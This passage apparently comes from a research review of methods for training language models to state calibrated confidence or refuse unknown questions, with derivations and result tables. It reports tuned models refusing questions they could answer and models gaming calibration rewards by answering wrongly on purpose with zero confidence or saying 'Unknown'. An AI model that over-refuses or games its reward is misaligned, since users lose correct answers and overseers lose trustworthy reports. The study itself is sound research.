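Zhang and colleagues measured average precision, which is high when correct answers rank above wrong ones. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning by less than half a point on the topics used in training. On new topics, R-Tuning scored 77.3 and ordinary fine-tuning 64.1 with a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, but with the 7-billion-parameter model R-Tuning did worse, scoring 74.6 to ordinary fine-tuning's 78.1.

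The tuned models also refused to answer 87% to 99% of questions that have no answer, such as the lifespan of an invented animal, whereas the original models refused 2% to 28%. This is only weak evidence that the tuned models can tell what they know from what they don't, because a model that also refused many questions it could answer would score just as well.

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, measured both kinds of mistake. They sampled several answers from Llama 2 chat models to each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions and compared three ways of labelling them:

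- *Absolute* treats a question as known if the share of correct answers reaches a threshold. The model learns to give a correct answer to known questions and an apology to the rest.
- *Confidence* uses the same threshold but adds an opening such as "I'm about 90% confident" to the answers it keeps.
- *Multisample* labels every sampled answer separately. Nine correct answers and one wrong one become nine training examples with an answer and one with a refusal.

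All three use correctness, so under Multisample ten answers that agreed on 1874 would become ten refusals.

Yang and colleagues' *prudence score* looks at questions the model failed before training and still does not answer correctly, and gives the share it now declines. Their *over-conservativeness score* is the share of questions the model used to answer correctly but now refuses. They combine the two:

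honesty = ½ × (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness)

A model that never refuses and one that always refuses both score 0.5. Yang and colleagues report that fine-tuning markedly improved this score with little loss of helpfulness, and that prompting alone was not enough.

### Labels without an answer key

Checking answers requires an answer key, which can be expensive to produce in specialist fields. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried a version of R-Tuning that samples ten answers to each question and calculates their entropy. It adds "I am unsure" to the half of the questions with the highest entropy, regardless of the model's accuracy. This version usually ranked answers better than the original, though not for the largest model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects.

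In *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) use token probabilities instead to label questions as known or unknown. Their method, CoKE, has a Llama 2 chat model answer TriviaQA questions by greedy decoding and finds the least probable token in each answer. If that token's probability is above an upper threshold, the question counts as known and the model learns to keep its answer. If it is below a lower threshold, the model learns to reply "Unknow". CoKE leaves out the questions in between.

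For each question, CoKE also asks the model whether it knows the answer, what the answer is, and whether it is sure of a given answer. An extra loss term penalises disagreement among the three responses. On TriviaQA, the 7-billion-parameter model was consistent across differently worded prompts in 92% of cases with this term and 46% without it.

On TriviaQA, that model still answered 76.1% of the questions it had previously got right, refused 22.3% and got 1.6% wrong. Of the questions it had got wrong, it refused 70.3% and gave another wrong answer to 26.0%. Training worked only slightly better here than a simple threshold on token probabilities. The average of the success rates on known and unknown questions was 75.0 for CoKE and 74.8 for the best threshold. The advantage was larger on two datasets that weren't used to train CoKE, where it scored 70.1 against 66.4 and 77.0 against 75.1.

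Labels of this kind can reinforce a model's confident errors. If the model gives the wrong year, 1874, a probability of 0.98, CoKE will train it to keep that answer. Labels based on agreement have the same problem when an error repeats across samples.

In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) train a confidence score on both agreement and correctness. Their method, EliCal, first trains the score on agreement among sampled answers to about 560,000 questions, then corrects it using only 1,000 questions with answers marked right or wrong. They report that this performs about 98% as well as training on correctness labels for the whole set. The model can learn from the 1,000 questions that its scores are generally too high, but it probably cannot discover many of its particular false beliefs on other questions.

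### A partly known subject

The methods differ in where they attach the label.

| Method | Source of the label | What it attaches to | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Accuracy on similar questions | The finished answer | A number or word |
| P(IK) | Share of 30 answers that are correct | The question | A number, before any answer |
| R-Tuning | One answer checked against a key | The finished answer | "I am sure" or "I am unsure" |
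| Absolute and Confidence | Share of sampled answers that are correct | The question | An answer or a refusal, with confidence in the second method |
| Multisample | Correctness of each sampled answer | The finished answer | An answer or a refusal |
| CoKE | Least probable token in the answer | The question | An answer or "Unknow" |

None of these methods attaches a statement of confidence or ignorance to part of an answer. This matters little if the user asks only for Torvik's birth year. But suppose we apply the same method to requests for biographies, and the model always gets four facts about Torvik right and her birth year wrong.

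If a biography counts as correct only when every claim is true, all the samples fail. R-Tuning then puts "I am unsure" after the entire biography, and Absolute teaches the model to refuse the request, so the user doesn't get the four true claims. If 70% true claims are enough, the biography counts as known, and Absolute trains the model on text the model wrote, including the false year. No threshold can make the model give the four true claims and leave out the false one.

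A model that gives a percentage doesn't have to choose between answering and refusing, but "80% confident" applies equally to Torvik's birthplace and birth year. CoKE comes closest to finding the error, since the least probable token might well be in the year. But it uses that token to label the whole question and discards the token's position.

The scoring can have the same effect. Yang and colleagues classify a response as "I don't know" if it contains a phrase such as "I'm not familiar with". A biography that gave four facts and used such a phrase about the birth year would therefore count as "I don't know". Models occasionally admitted uncertainty and also gave a correct answer, and Yang and colleagues count these responses as correct in the accuracy score but not in the honesty score. Chen, Liang and colleagues restricted their study to short answers, partly to avoid questions that involve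 several pieces of knowledge, and they name long answers as a limitation.

### Refusing too much

Even with one-fact questions, training can make a model refuse things it knows. A variant of R-Tuning shows this clearly. It replaces the answers to uncertain questions with phrases such as "It is not known", so that the model must either answer or refuse. Zhang and colleagues report how many ParaRel questions the tuned models answered and how accurate the original models were on those questions. From these figures one can calculate the share of the original model's correct answers that training turned into refusals:

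| Original model | Topics used in training | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 12% | 37% |
| LLaMA-7B | 16% | 49% |
| LLaMA-13B | 17% | 40% |

This is essentially Yang and colleagues' over-conservativeness score, and it more than doubles for every model when the topic changes.

On new topics, the original LLaMA-7B answered 34% of questions correctly and 66% incorrectly. After training, it answered 20% correctly and 9% incorrectly, and refused the rest. Whether it is worth losing correct answers to avoid wrong ones depends on how much harm an error does, so it may be worthwhile in medicine but not in a pub quiz.

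Zhang and colleagues do not recommend this variant. They prefer the original method because it keeps the answer next to the statement of uncertainty, so a user can choose how much risk to accept. This is a good reason when answers are short, but in a long answer the user still has to find out which claim the uncertainty refers to.

### Transfer to new topics

Kadavath and colleagues found early evidence that P(IK) may transfer poorly to new tasks. They trained one version of P(IK) on trivia alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and programming. Neither version was trained on the word problems. The table shows AUROC for the 52-billion-parameter model.

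| Test | Trained on trivia | Trained on four kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Programming | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The version trained only on trivia transferred very well to arithmetic but was only slightly better than chance on story completion. Broader training helped everywhere, including on the word problems. But scores on the word problems were still miscalibrated, going from mostly too low to too high.

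Zhang and colleagues also found that training on several tasks helped. R-Tuning on a mixture of five datasets ranked answers on a sixth better than the comparison methods did, and they describe refusal as a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks. The refusal rates on new ParaRel topics make that description seem optimistic, because a model can learn to refuse in general without learning when it should still answer.

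Chen, Liang and colleagues ran a more direct test, comparing CoKE with training that used the answer key to teach the model to reply "Unknow" to questions it had got wrong. Both methods used only TriviaQA for training. The figures are for the 7-billion-parameter model, and "known" questions are those the original model answered correctly.

| Test | Known questions still answered correctly: answer key / CoKE | Unknown questions refused or answered correctly: answer key / CoKE |
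|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 80.8% / 76.1% | 78.0% / 74.0% |
| Natural Questions | 45.5% / 56.0% | 87.6% / 84.2% |
| PopQA | 62.8% / 71.1% | 83.6% / 83.0% |

Training with the answer key scored higher than CoKE on TriviaQA, but it lost more than half of the known answers on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Chen, Liang and colleagues conclude that labels from the model's own signals, which CoKE uses, generalise better. For the 13-billion-parameter model, though, the average of the two success rates on Natural Questions was nearly the same, at 69.2 for CoKE and 69.3 for the answer key. On PopQA, CoKE scored higher, at 76.4 against 73.6.

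EliCal supports the same conclusion. Ni and colleagues report that it did significantly better on MMLU, which was not in its training data, than training on correctness labels alone. This makes sense if agreement labels teach a model to use a signal it already has, while correctness labels partly teach it which topics are difficult. But the largest model in either study has 14 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence of how today's strongest models would respond.

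Chen, de Melo and colleagues estimate question-level confidence without training, for instance to decide when to look something up, because fine-tuning is expensive and may not transfer well. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) still used R-Tuning for models that consult retrieved documents, citing its broad adoption.

### Scores that hardly vary

Supervised training can also produce nearly the same confidence for every question. When P(IK) was trained only on trivia, it gave uniformly low scores on story completion. Its Brier score there was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would get. Adding story completion to the training data lowered the Brier score to 0.108, so in this case the uniformly low scores came from a lack of relevant examples.

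The labels can have a similar effect. Suppose a model answers 80% of a group of questions correctly and cannot tell which ones it will get wrong. Squared error and cross-entropy are smallest when the model gives every question a score of 0.8. This is the constant-score problem from the earlier ten-question example. Lin and colleagues' labels encourage a constant score within each type of question, because they assign the same number to every answer of that type.

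P(IK) and EliCal sample many answers per question, which gives more varied labels but cannot help if nothing in the question indicates whether the model knows the answer. Lin and colleagues chose supervised learning partly because it was easier to run through OpenAI's interface, though they considered reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule more principled. Later methods such as SaySelf and ConfTuner instead score the confidence the model states.

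## How are models rewarded for one calibrated score?

Reinforcement learning needs no confidence labels. The model responds to a question, a program gives the response a number called a reward, and training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. Developers mostly use this method to improve reasoning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

That reward encourages guessing. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of guessing Elna Torvik's birth year correctly. A guess earns 0.05 on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so any chance of being right makes guessing the better choice. A lucky guess also earns as much as a correct answer the model was sure of. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which models became overconfident after reinforcement learning, even when they had been well calibrated beforehand.

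One remedy is to penalise errors. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme by Kalai and colleagues in which a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) for some threshold t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75%. But people differ in how much risk they accept, and if the model states a probability, each user can choose a threshold afterwards.

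### The RLCR reward

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". The model writes an answer and a confidence q. The reward is the usual 1 or 0 for correctness, written y, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence:

R = y − (q − y)²

A correct answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the average reward is

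E = p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

Multiplying out the brackets gives 2pq − q², which one can rewrite as

E = p² − (q − p)²

Only the second term depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when q = p, so honesty earns the most. The honest reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. For p = 0.6:

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
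|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

RLCR is closely related to the scheme with a threshold. Its reward can be built from a separate quiz for every threshold t between 0 and 1, where a correct answer earns 2(1 − t), a wrong one loses 2t, and abstaining earns 0. A model that states a confidence of q answers every quiz with a threshold below q and abstains from the rest. Adding up its rewards (by integrating from 0 to q) gives 2q − q² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward. Tan and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant bonus, any reward that favours both honesty and correct answers has this form with different weights on the thresholds, so choosing a scoring rule means choosing which thresholds matter most.

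### Why the scoring rule must be bounded

The Brier score can't be swapped for just any proper scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, a correct answer earns ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). If we add this to the reward of 1 or 0 for correctness, an honest model earns on average

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.5, the expected reward is −0.19. The model could get 0 instead by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues calculate that this gives a higher expected reward whenever p is below about 0.65.

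The trick works because a correct answer with low confidence can earn less than a wrong answer with the same confidence. At a confidence of 0.1, a correct answer earns 1 + ln 0.1 = −1.30 and a wrong one earns ln 0.9 = −0.11. A bigger reward for correctness would fix this at 0.1, but ln q falls without limit as the confidence q approaches 0, so no fixed reward is big enough at every confidence. Damani and colleagues therefore require a bounded scoring rule, which limits the possible loss so that a large enough reward for correctness always outweighs it.

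Even a bounded scoring rule can favor wrong answers if it is given too much weight. If RLCR counted the Brier score double, a correct answer with a confidence of 0.1 would earn −0.62 and a wrong one −0.02. With RLCR's actual weighting, a correct answer with confidence q earns 2q more than a wrong one with the same confidence, so the wrong answer never earns more.

### How well RLCR works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions from a modified version of HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, which the original dataset mixes with eight irrelevant ones. The modified version removes one relevant paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacks information it needs. The model reasons about the question, answers it, analyses its own uncertainty and then states its confidence as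 a number.

They compared this with a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which was rewarded only with the 1 or 0 for correctness and was asked for a confidence score only at test time. They also compared it with the average token probability of that model's final answer. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

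| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Its answer's token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

A model that is right 63% of the time and always claims to be certain would have an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.5. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had these same scores, so it probably stated a confidence close to 100% almost every time.

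RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by about one point. It was less successful at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Its Brier score was 0.21, only slightly better than the roughly 0.235 that a constant score of 0.62 would have achieved. On these questions a user can take the model's percentages at face value, but a random incorrect answer will still receive a higher score than a random correct one about three times in ten, counting each tie as half. The token probabilities ranked the HotpotQA answers slightly better, despite their very poor calibration.

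RLCR had a clearer advantage in ranking on the other datasets, though an ECE of 0.21 is still large. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to each question and added up the model's confidence in the different answers. Since only one can be correct, the total should be at most 1. It was close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on other datasets, so the model was still too confident in answers that contradict each other.

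Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip its analysis of uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the same analysis to the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* reports a similar result. Its reward is 2q − q² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is equivalent to the RLCR reward. On a set of factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers with a confidence above 0.7 dropped from 88.6% to 3.9%. The Brier score was 0.166, well below the 0.230 that would result from giving every answer a confidence of 0.358, so here the confidence scores carried more information about which answers were right.

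Other experiments found a larger loss of accuracy. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained models on mathematics with each reward separately and tested them on six sets of problems, including some from difficult competitions. Qwen2.5-7B had an average accuracy of 56.9% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 54.8% with RLCR. For a version of Llama-8B already trained to reason, the figures were 59.5% and 52.1%. Damani and colleagues proved only that the best possible behaviour under the reward sacrifices no accuracy, not that training will find that behaviour.

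Lee and Lee's own method has the model give a separate confidence score for its reasoning as a whole. If the answer is correct, the reward falls as the two scores move apart, and if the answer is wrong, it falls as confidence in the reasoning rises. This brought accuracy back up to 56.5% for Qwen and 56.7% for Llama, with a lower ECE than RLCR for both. Qwen's AUROC rose only from 0.58 to 0.60, while a separate model trained only to estimate confidence reached 0.72.

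### Other scoring rules and training methods

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic score but avoids the incentive to give wrong answers. The model first answers the question, and training then treats that answer as fixed and rewards only the choice of confidence. Because ln 0 is undefined, the reward calculation also keeps the confidence slightly away from 0 and 1.

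The logarithmic score penalizes extreme overconfidence much more heavily than the Brier score does. If confidence in a wrong answer rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the logarithmic penalty doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, while the Brier penalty rises only from 0.81 to 0.98.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA and had it state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023, AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859, and accuracy stayed at 63.1%. A small classifier trained on the model's internal states was about as well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.019, but had a lower AUROC of 0.817.

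The results on other topics were worse. On medical questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 after training and AUROC rose from 0.508 to 0.665. On common-sense questions, AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639, but ECE also rose slightly, from 0.282 to 0.293. Both tests used multiple-choice questions, so the format changed along with the subject.

*ConfTuner*, by Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), doesn't use reinforcement learning at all. The model answers a question, and a program marks the answer right or wrong. The method then reads the probability the model gives to each possible confidence token, such as every whole number from 0 to 100, and calculates

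loss = Σ w(i) × (y − i/100)²

Here w(i) is the probability of the token for i%, rescaled so that the probabilities of the confidence tokens add to 1. Suppose the model wrongly says that Torvik was born in 1874, with a 70% chance of stating 90% confidence and a 30% chance of stating 20%. The loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.58. Swapping the two chances would lower it to 0.27. Because the formula includes every confidence token, training can make a low number more likely before the model ever writes one. Li and colleagues prove that the average loss is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the token closest to its true chance of being right.

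Li and colleagues compared ConfTuner with SaySelf, a 2024 method by Xu and colleagues that trains a model to state its confidence and explain its uncertainty in writing. SaySelf first uses supervised training on confidence labels based on agreement among several responses, then applies reinforcement learning with a quadratic reward similar to the Brier score. Li and colleagues retrained SaySelf on the same models they used for ConfTuner. The table shows ECE on HotpotQA, which both methods used for training.

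| Model | No training | SaySelf | ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.336 | 0.041 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 | 0.540 | 0.421 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677 | 0.554 | 0.103 |

SaySelf improved calibration on all three models, but ConfTuner did considerably better. Averaged over five datasets, four of them absent from training, Llama's ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108 with ConfTuner and to 0.249 with SaySelf. SaySelf was a competitor's baseline in this comparison, so the results may not show it at its best. Qwen was still very poorly calibrated after ConfTuner training, with an ECE of 0.421, so a loss minimized by calibrated confidence doesn't guarantee that training will produce it.

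### Collapse into wrong answers and refusals

If a model can change its answers and the reward depends only on calibration, it can easily earn the maximum by being wrong on purpose and reporting zero confidence. Under the Brier score alone, a model that reports its true probability p of being correct loses p(1 − p) on average. This loss is zero when p is either 1 or 0, and guaranteeing a wrong answer takes far less skill than guaranteeing a correct one.

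Tan and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with different rewards on two mathematics datasets and two versions of HotpotQA. The table shows accuracy on their version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
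| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The models sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. When the Brier score counts double, a model that has probability p of being right and reports p as its confidence receives an average reward of 2p² − p, which is negative if p is below 0.5. On a question it would get right 40% of the time, the model therefore averages −0.08 if it answers and 0 if it replies "Unknown". This explains why the losses were proportionally largest on hard questions. Users also lose the answers that would have been correct, as they do with models that learned from examples to refuse too often.

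The usual calibration measures would not reveal this problem, because a model that answers "Unknown" to everything with a confidence of 0 has a perfect ECE and Brier score. A study of this kind of training therefore has to report accuracy as well.

Models don't always give up when the reward gives them an incentive to. Doubling the Brier score barely affected accuracy on the BigMath mathematics dataset but reduced it to almost zero on DeepMath, another mathematics dataset. Tan and colleagues also found no collapse when they divided the logarithmic score by about 5.3. At that weight, giving up raises the expected reward only when the chance of being right is below about 1.3%, and a minimum stated confidence of about 0.5% would remove even that incentive.

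Another solution is to reward different parts of the response separately. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), a different team from ConfTuner's, do this in *Confidence Before Answering*. Their method, CoCA, has the model state its confidence first and then answer:

1. The model produces several responses to a question, each with a confidence score and an answer.
2. A program marks the answers and calculates the share that are correct.
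3. Each confidence score loses the squared difference between it and this share, and the result affects only the tokens of the confidence score.
4. Each answer earns 1 or 0 for correctness, and this affects only the tokens of the answer.

The model can't earn a better confidence reward by making its answer worse, because the training doesn't apply that reward to the answer's tokens. After CoCA training on mathematics, the ECE of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 fell from 0.54 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.14 on factual questions. Stating the confidence takes only about ten tokens, so a system can decide early whether to pass the question to another model. But like P(IK), the score doesn't take into account the answer the model eventually gives.

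### How different rewards treat overconfidence

Several rewards can all be highest when a model states its true probability of being correct, yet lead to different errors, because training never reaches that optimum exactly. RLCR's reward penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence of equal size equally. If the true probability is 0.6, stating either 0.4 or 0.8 lowers the expected reward by 0.04 compared with stating 0.6.

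Tan and colleagues tested a reward that gives q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. The expected reward is highest when q equals the true probability of being correct, but overconfidence lowers it more than underconfidence does. If the true probability is 0.6, stating 0.8 lowers the expected reward by 0.077, while stating 0.4 lowers it by 0.038. They also built families of rewards that penalize either overconfidence or underconfidence more heavily, to different degrees. In most of their experiments, the trained models became less overconfident as the reward penalized overconfidence more, as the theory predicts.

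In medicine, it might be sensible for developers to accept some underconfidence in return for fewer confident mistakes. But training with the reward that punished overconfidence most also led to much lower accuracy on DeepMath. Accuracy on the easy questions was 33%, compared with 51% for RLCR's reward and 53% for rewarding correctness alone. The harsher reward gives no incentive to answer wrongly, so some other difficulty in training must have caused the drop.

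### A model's initial confidence habits

Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model produces. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three recent models before any confidence training. All three models gave nearly all their answers one of a few high confidence scores, and fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5. This was also true of wrong answers.

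Such habits are hard to change. If the model has a 1% chance of stating 0.2 on a given question, there is only about a 28% chance that any of 32 sampled responses will include that score. Wang and colleagues also prove that the training pressure on each confidence score is proportional to how often the model already states it. If a response deserves a confidence of 0.2 but the model almost always writes 0.9, training does little to make 0.9 less likely or 0.2 more likely. ConfTuner's loss doesn't depend on which scores happen to be sampled, but it has the same proportionality, so rare scores still get little weight.

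When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. They conclude that the model was moving probability between a few common scores to get the average right. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a difficult mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their conclusion is slightly overstated, because their own final tests show better discrimination after RLCR. Average AUROC rose from 0.72 for the original model to 0.82 after RLCR on mathematics, and from 0.66 to 0.69 on other subjects. The persistent habits seem to limit how much the model learns about ranking answers, but they don't entirely prevent it from learning.

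Their solution, CalibSFT, adds a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and the confidence label for each response is

label = ½ × (share of the 50 answers that are correct) + ½ × y

If 30 of the 50 responses are correct, the correct ones get a label of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The average label is still 0.6, the share that are correct, but unlike Lin and colleagues' labels for types of arithmetic, these labels differ between right and wrong answers. The training data contain equal numbers of responses for each label, so the model is trained on low scores as often as high ones. It learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the correct ones, which keeps it from learning to repeat its own mistakes.

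| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.80 | 0.255 | 0.61 |
| RLCR only | 0.145 | 0.82 | 0.312 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.86 | 0.182 | 0.71 |

The combination worked best in every column. CalibSFT alone reduced AUROC on other subjects from the original model's 0.66 to 0.61, another case in which learning from examples transferred poorly. Wang and colleagues found similar benefits with four other forms of reinforcement learning, so training with CalibSFT first seems to help whichever reward is used next.

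### Rewards set across many questions

The rewards described so far compare each confidence score with the correctness of the model's answers to one question. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is the wrong target for selective prediction, where a user mainly needs good answers to rank above bad ones. They say that rewarding each answer separately pushes scores towards 0 and 1, where they can no longer be used to compare answers. On average, the Brier score is still best when the confidence score equals the true probability, so their objection is to what happens in training rather than to the scoring rule itself.

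Their method, CARE, calculates rewards for a whole batch of answers:

1. The model answers a batch of questions several times and states a confidence for each answer.
2. A program sorts the answers by confidence and finds the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted answers within a limit, such as 5%.
3. Correct answers above the threshold and wrong answers below it earn a reward, which grows with their distance from the threshold. Answers on the wrong side lose the same amount.
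4. The program repeats this for several error limits.

For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and the distance from it is squared, a correct answer with a confidence of 0.7 earns 0.04, and a correct answer with a confidence of 0.3 loses 0.04. CARE also rewards variety in the scores, so the model doesn't keep repeating 0.8 and 0.9. It still includes the usual rewards for correctness and the Brier score, though removing the Brier score made little difference.

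Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained Qwen2.5-7B with each method and measured *coverage at 5% risk*, the largest share of answers a user can accept with at most 5% of the accepted answers being wrong.

| Training and test | RLCR | CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, tested on mathematics | 0.8% | 42.4% |
| HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | 34.7% | 74.7% |
| HotpotQA, tested on other subjects | 12.3% | 23.6% |

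Accuracy on mathematics was 73.1% for both methods, and CARE's was slightly higher in the other two tests. But the coverage measure penalizes tied scores heavily. If a model gives its highest score to a large group of answers and 6% of them are wrong, its coverage will usually be zero, even if its scores are otherwise sensible. The jump in coverage from 0.8% to 42.4% therefore exaggerates the difference in overall ranking. The average error rate across all levels of coverage fell more moderately on mathematics, from 19.3% to 12.5%.

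A second model, Gemma 4 E2B, gave more mixed results. After training on HotpotQA, CARE had 58.2% coverage on that dataset and RLCR had zero, but at 10% risk they were nearly equal, at 93.6% and 92.3%. On other subjects, RLCR had higher coverage at 5% risk, at 7.8% against CARE's 5.0%. CARE looks most useful when the acceptable error rate is low and the questions resemble the training data.

Batch size also matters. On mathematics, comparing only the 32 answers to one question gave zero coverage at 5% risk, while comparing 384 answers to different questions gave 42.4%. Adding thousands of older answers reduced coverage to zero again, probably because the model had changed since it generated them.

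### One correctness label per answer

All these methods depend on a program that marks each answer as right or wrong. RLCR's experiments on HotpotQA require an exact match with the answer key. Rewarding Doubt accepts an answer on TriviaQA if its word-overlap score with the key is above 0.5. CoCA averages the marks for several answers, and CARE uses marks from many questions, but every mark covers a complete answer. Tan and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest extending their work to partial credit.

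Suppose we used RLCR to train a model on the Torvik biography, which has four true claims and a false birth year. If the marking requires every claim to be true, y is 0 and the reward is −q², the same as for a biography with five false claims. If four true claims out of five are enough, y is 1 and the reward is 1 − (1 − q)², the same as for a biography with five true claims. Under either rule, the reward would be the same if the birthplace were false instead of the birth year.

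## Why can one score not show which claim is wrong?

The rewards described above stay the same if the error in Elna Torvik's biography moves from her birth year to her birthplace. Similarly, *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* points out that a user who knows only that a response has a confidence of 0.7 can't tell which sentence to trust. Better calibration will not solve this, even if it makes the score exactly right.

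### Two biographies with the same score

Suppose two models each write a biography with five claims. The numbers below are the probabilities that the claims are true, given everything the model knows, with the birth year last:

- First model: (0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.2)
- Second model: (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8)

If whole-response confidence means the expected share of true claims, it equals the mean of these probabilities, which is 0.8 for both models. A user who sees only that score can't tell that they should look up the birth year in the first biography and can probably rely on the rest, or that they have no reason to check one claim before another in the second.

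The score gives one equation with five unknowns. With a mean of 0.8, the birth year's probability could be anything from 0 (if the other four claims are certain) to 1. If n claims have a mean probability of m, the lowest possible probability for any one of them is 1 − n(1 − m), or 0 if that number is negative. A very high score can therefore guarantee that every claim has a high probability. If the mean of five claims is 0.98, each has a probability of at least 0.9, but a response with 50 claims would need a mean of 0.998 to give the same guarantee.

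Under the strict definition, a response is correct only if every claim is true, and these two biographies get different scores. If the claims are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.16 for the first and 0.33 for the second. But the first would still get 0.16 if the doubtful claim were the birthplace instead, and a biography whose five claims each had a 0.7 probability of being true would get 0.17.

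Even a reader who knows exactly how many claims are wrong cannot tell which ones they are. If one claim in five is wrong, it could be any of the five, and if four claims in 20 are wrong, there are 4,845 possible sets of four.

### Giving every claim the same score

A user could simply apply the 0.8 to each claim in the Torvik biography. Across many biographies with one false claim in five, these scores are perfectly calibrated, since 80% of the claims with a score of 0.8 are true. But true and false claims in the same biography always tie, so the AUROC within each biography is 0.5. The claim-level Brier score is

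(4 × 0.2² + 0.8²) / 5 = 0.16

If the four true claims instead get 0.95 and the false one gets 0.3, it falls to

(4 × 0.05² + 0.3²) / 5 = 0.02

The table adds a third case, in which the low score goes to the birthplace by mistake.

| Scores for the five claims | Mean score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC within the biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for all | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 for the false birth year, 0.95 for the rest | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
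| 0.3 for the true birthplace, 0.95 for the rest | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.375 |

As in the earlier example with ten answers, the scores that flag the error have a worse ECE than the identical scores. The last two rows have the same mean, so a user who sees only the mean can't tell whether the scores flag the false claim or a correct one.

### The lower limit on the Brier score

The 0.16 is an instance of a general limit. Suppose a share m of the claims in an answer is true and every claim gets the same score s. Then

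Brier = m(1 − s)² + (1 − m)s²

Multiplying out the brackets and regrouping gives

Brier = (s − m)² + m(1 − m)

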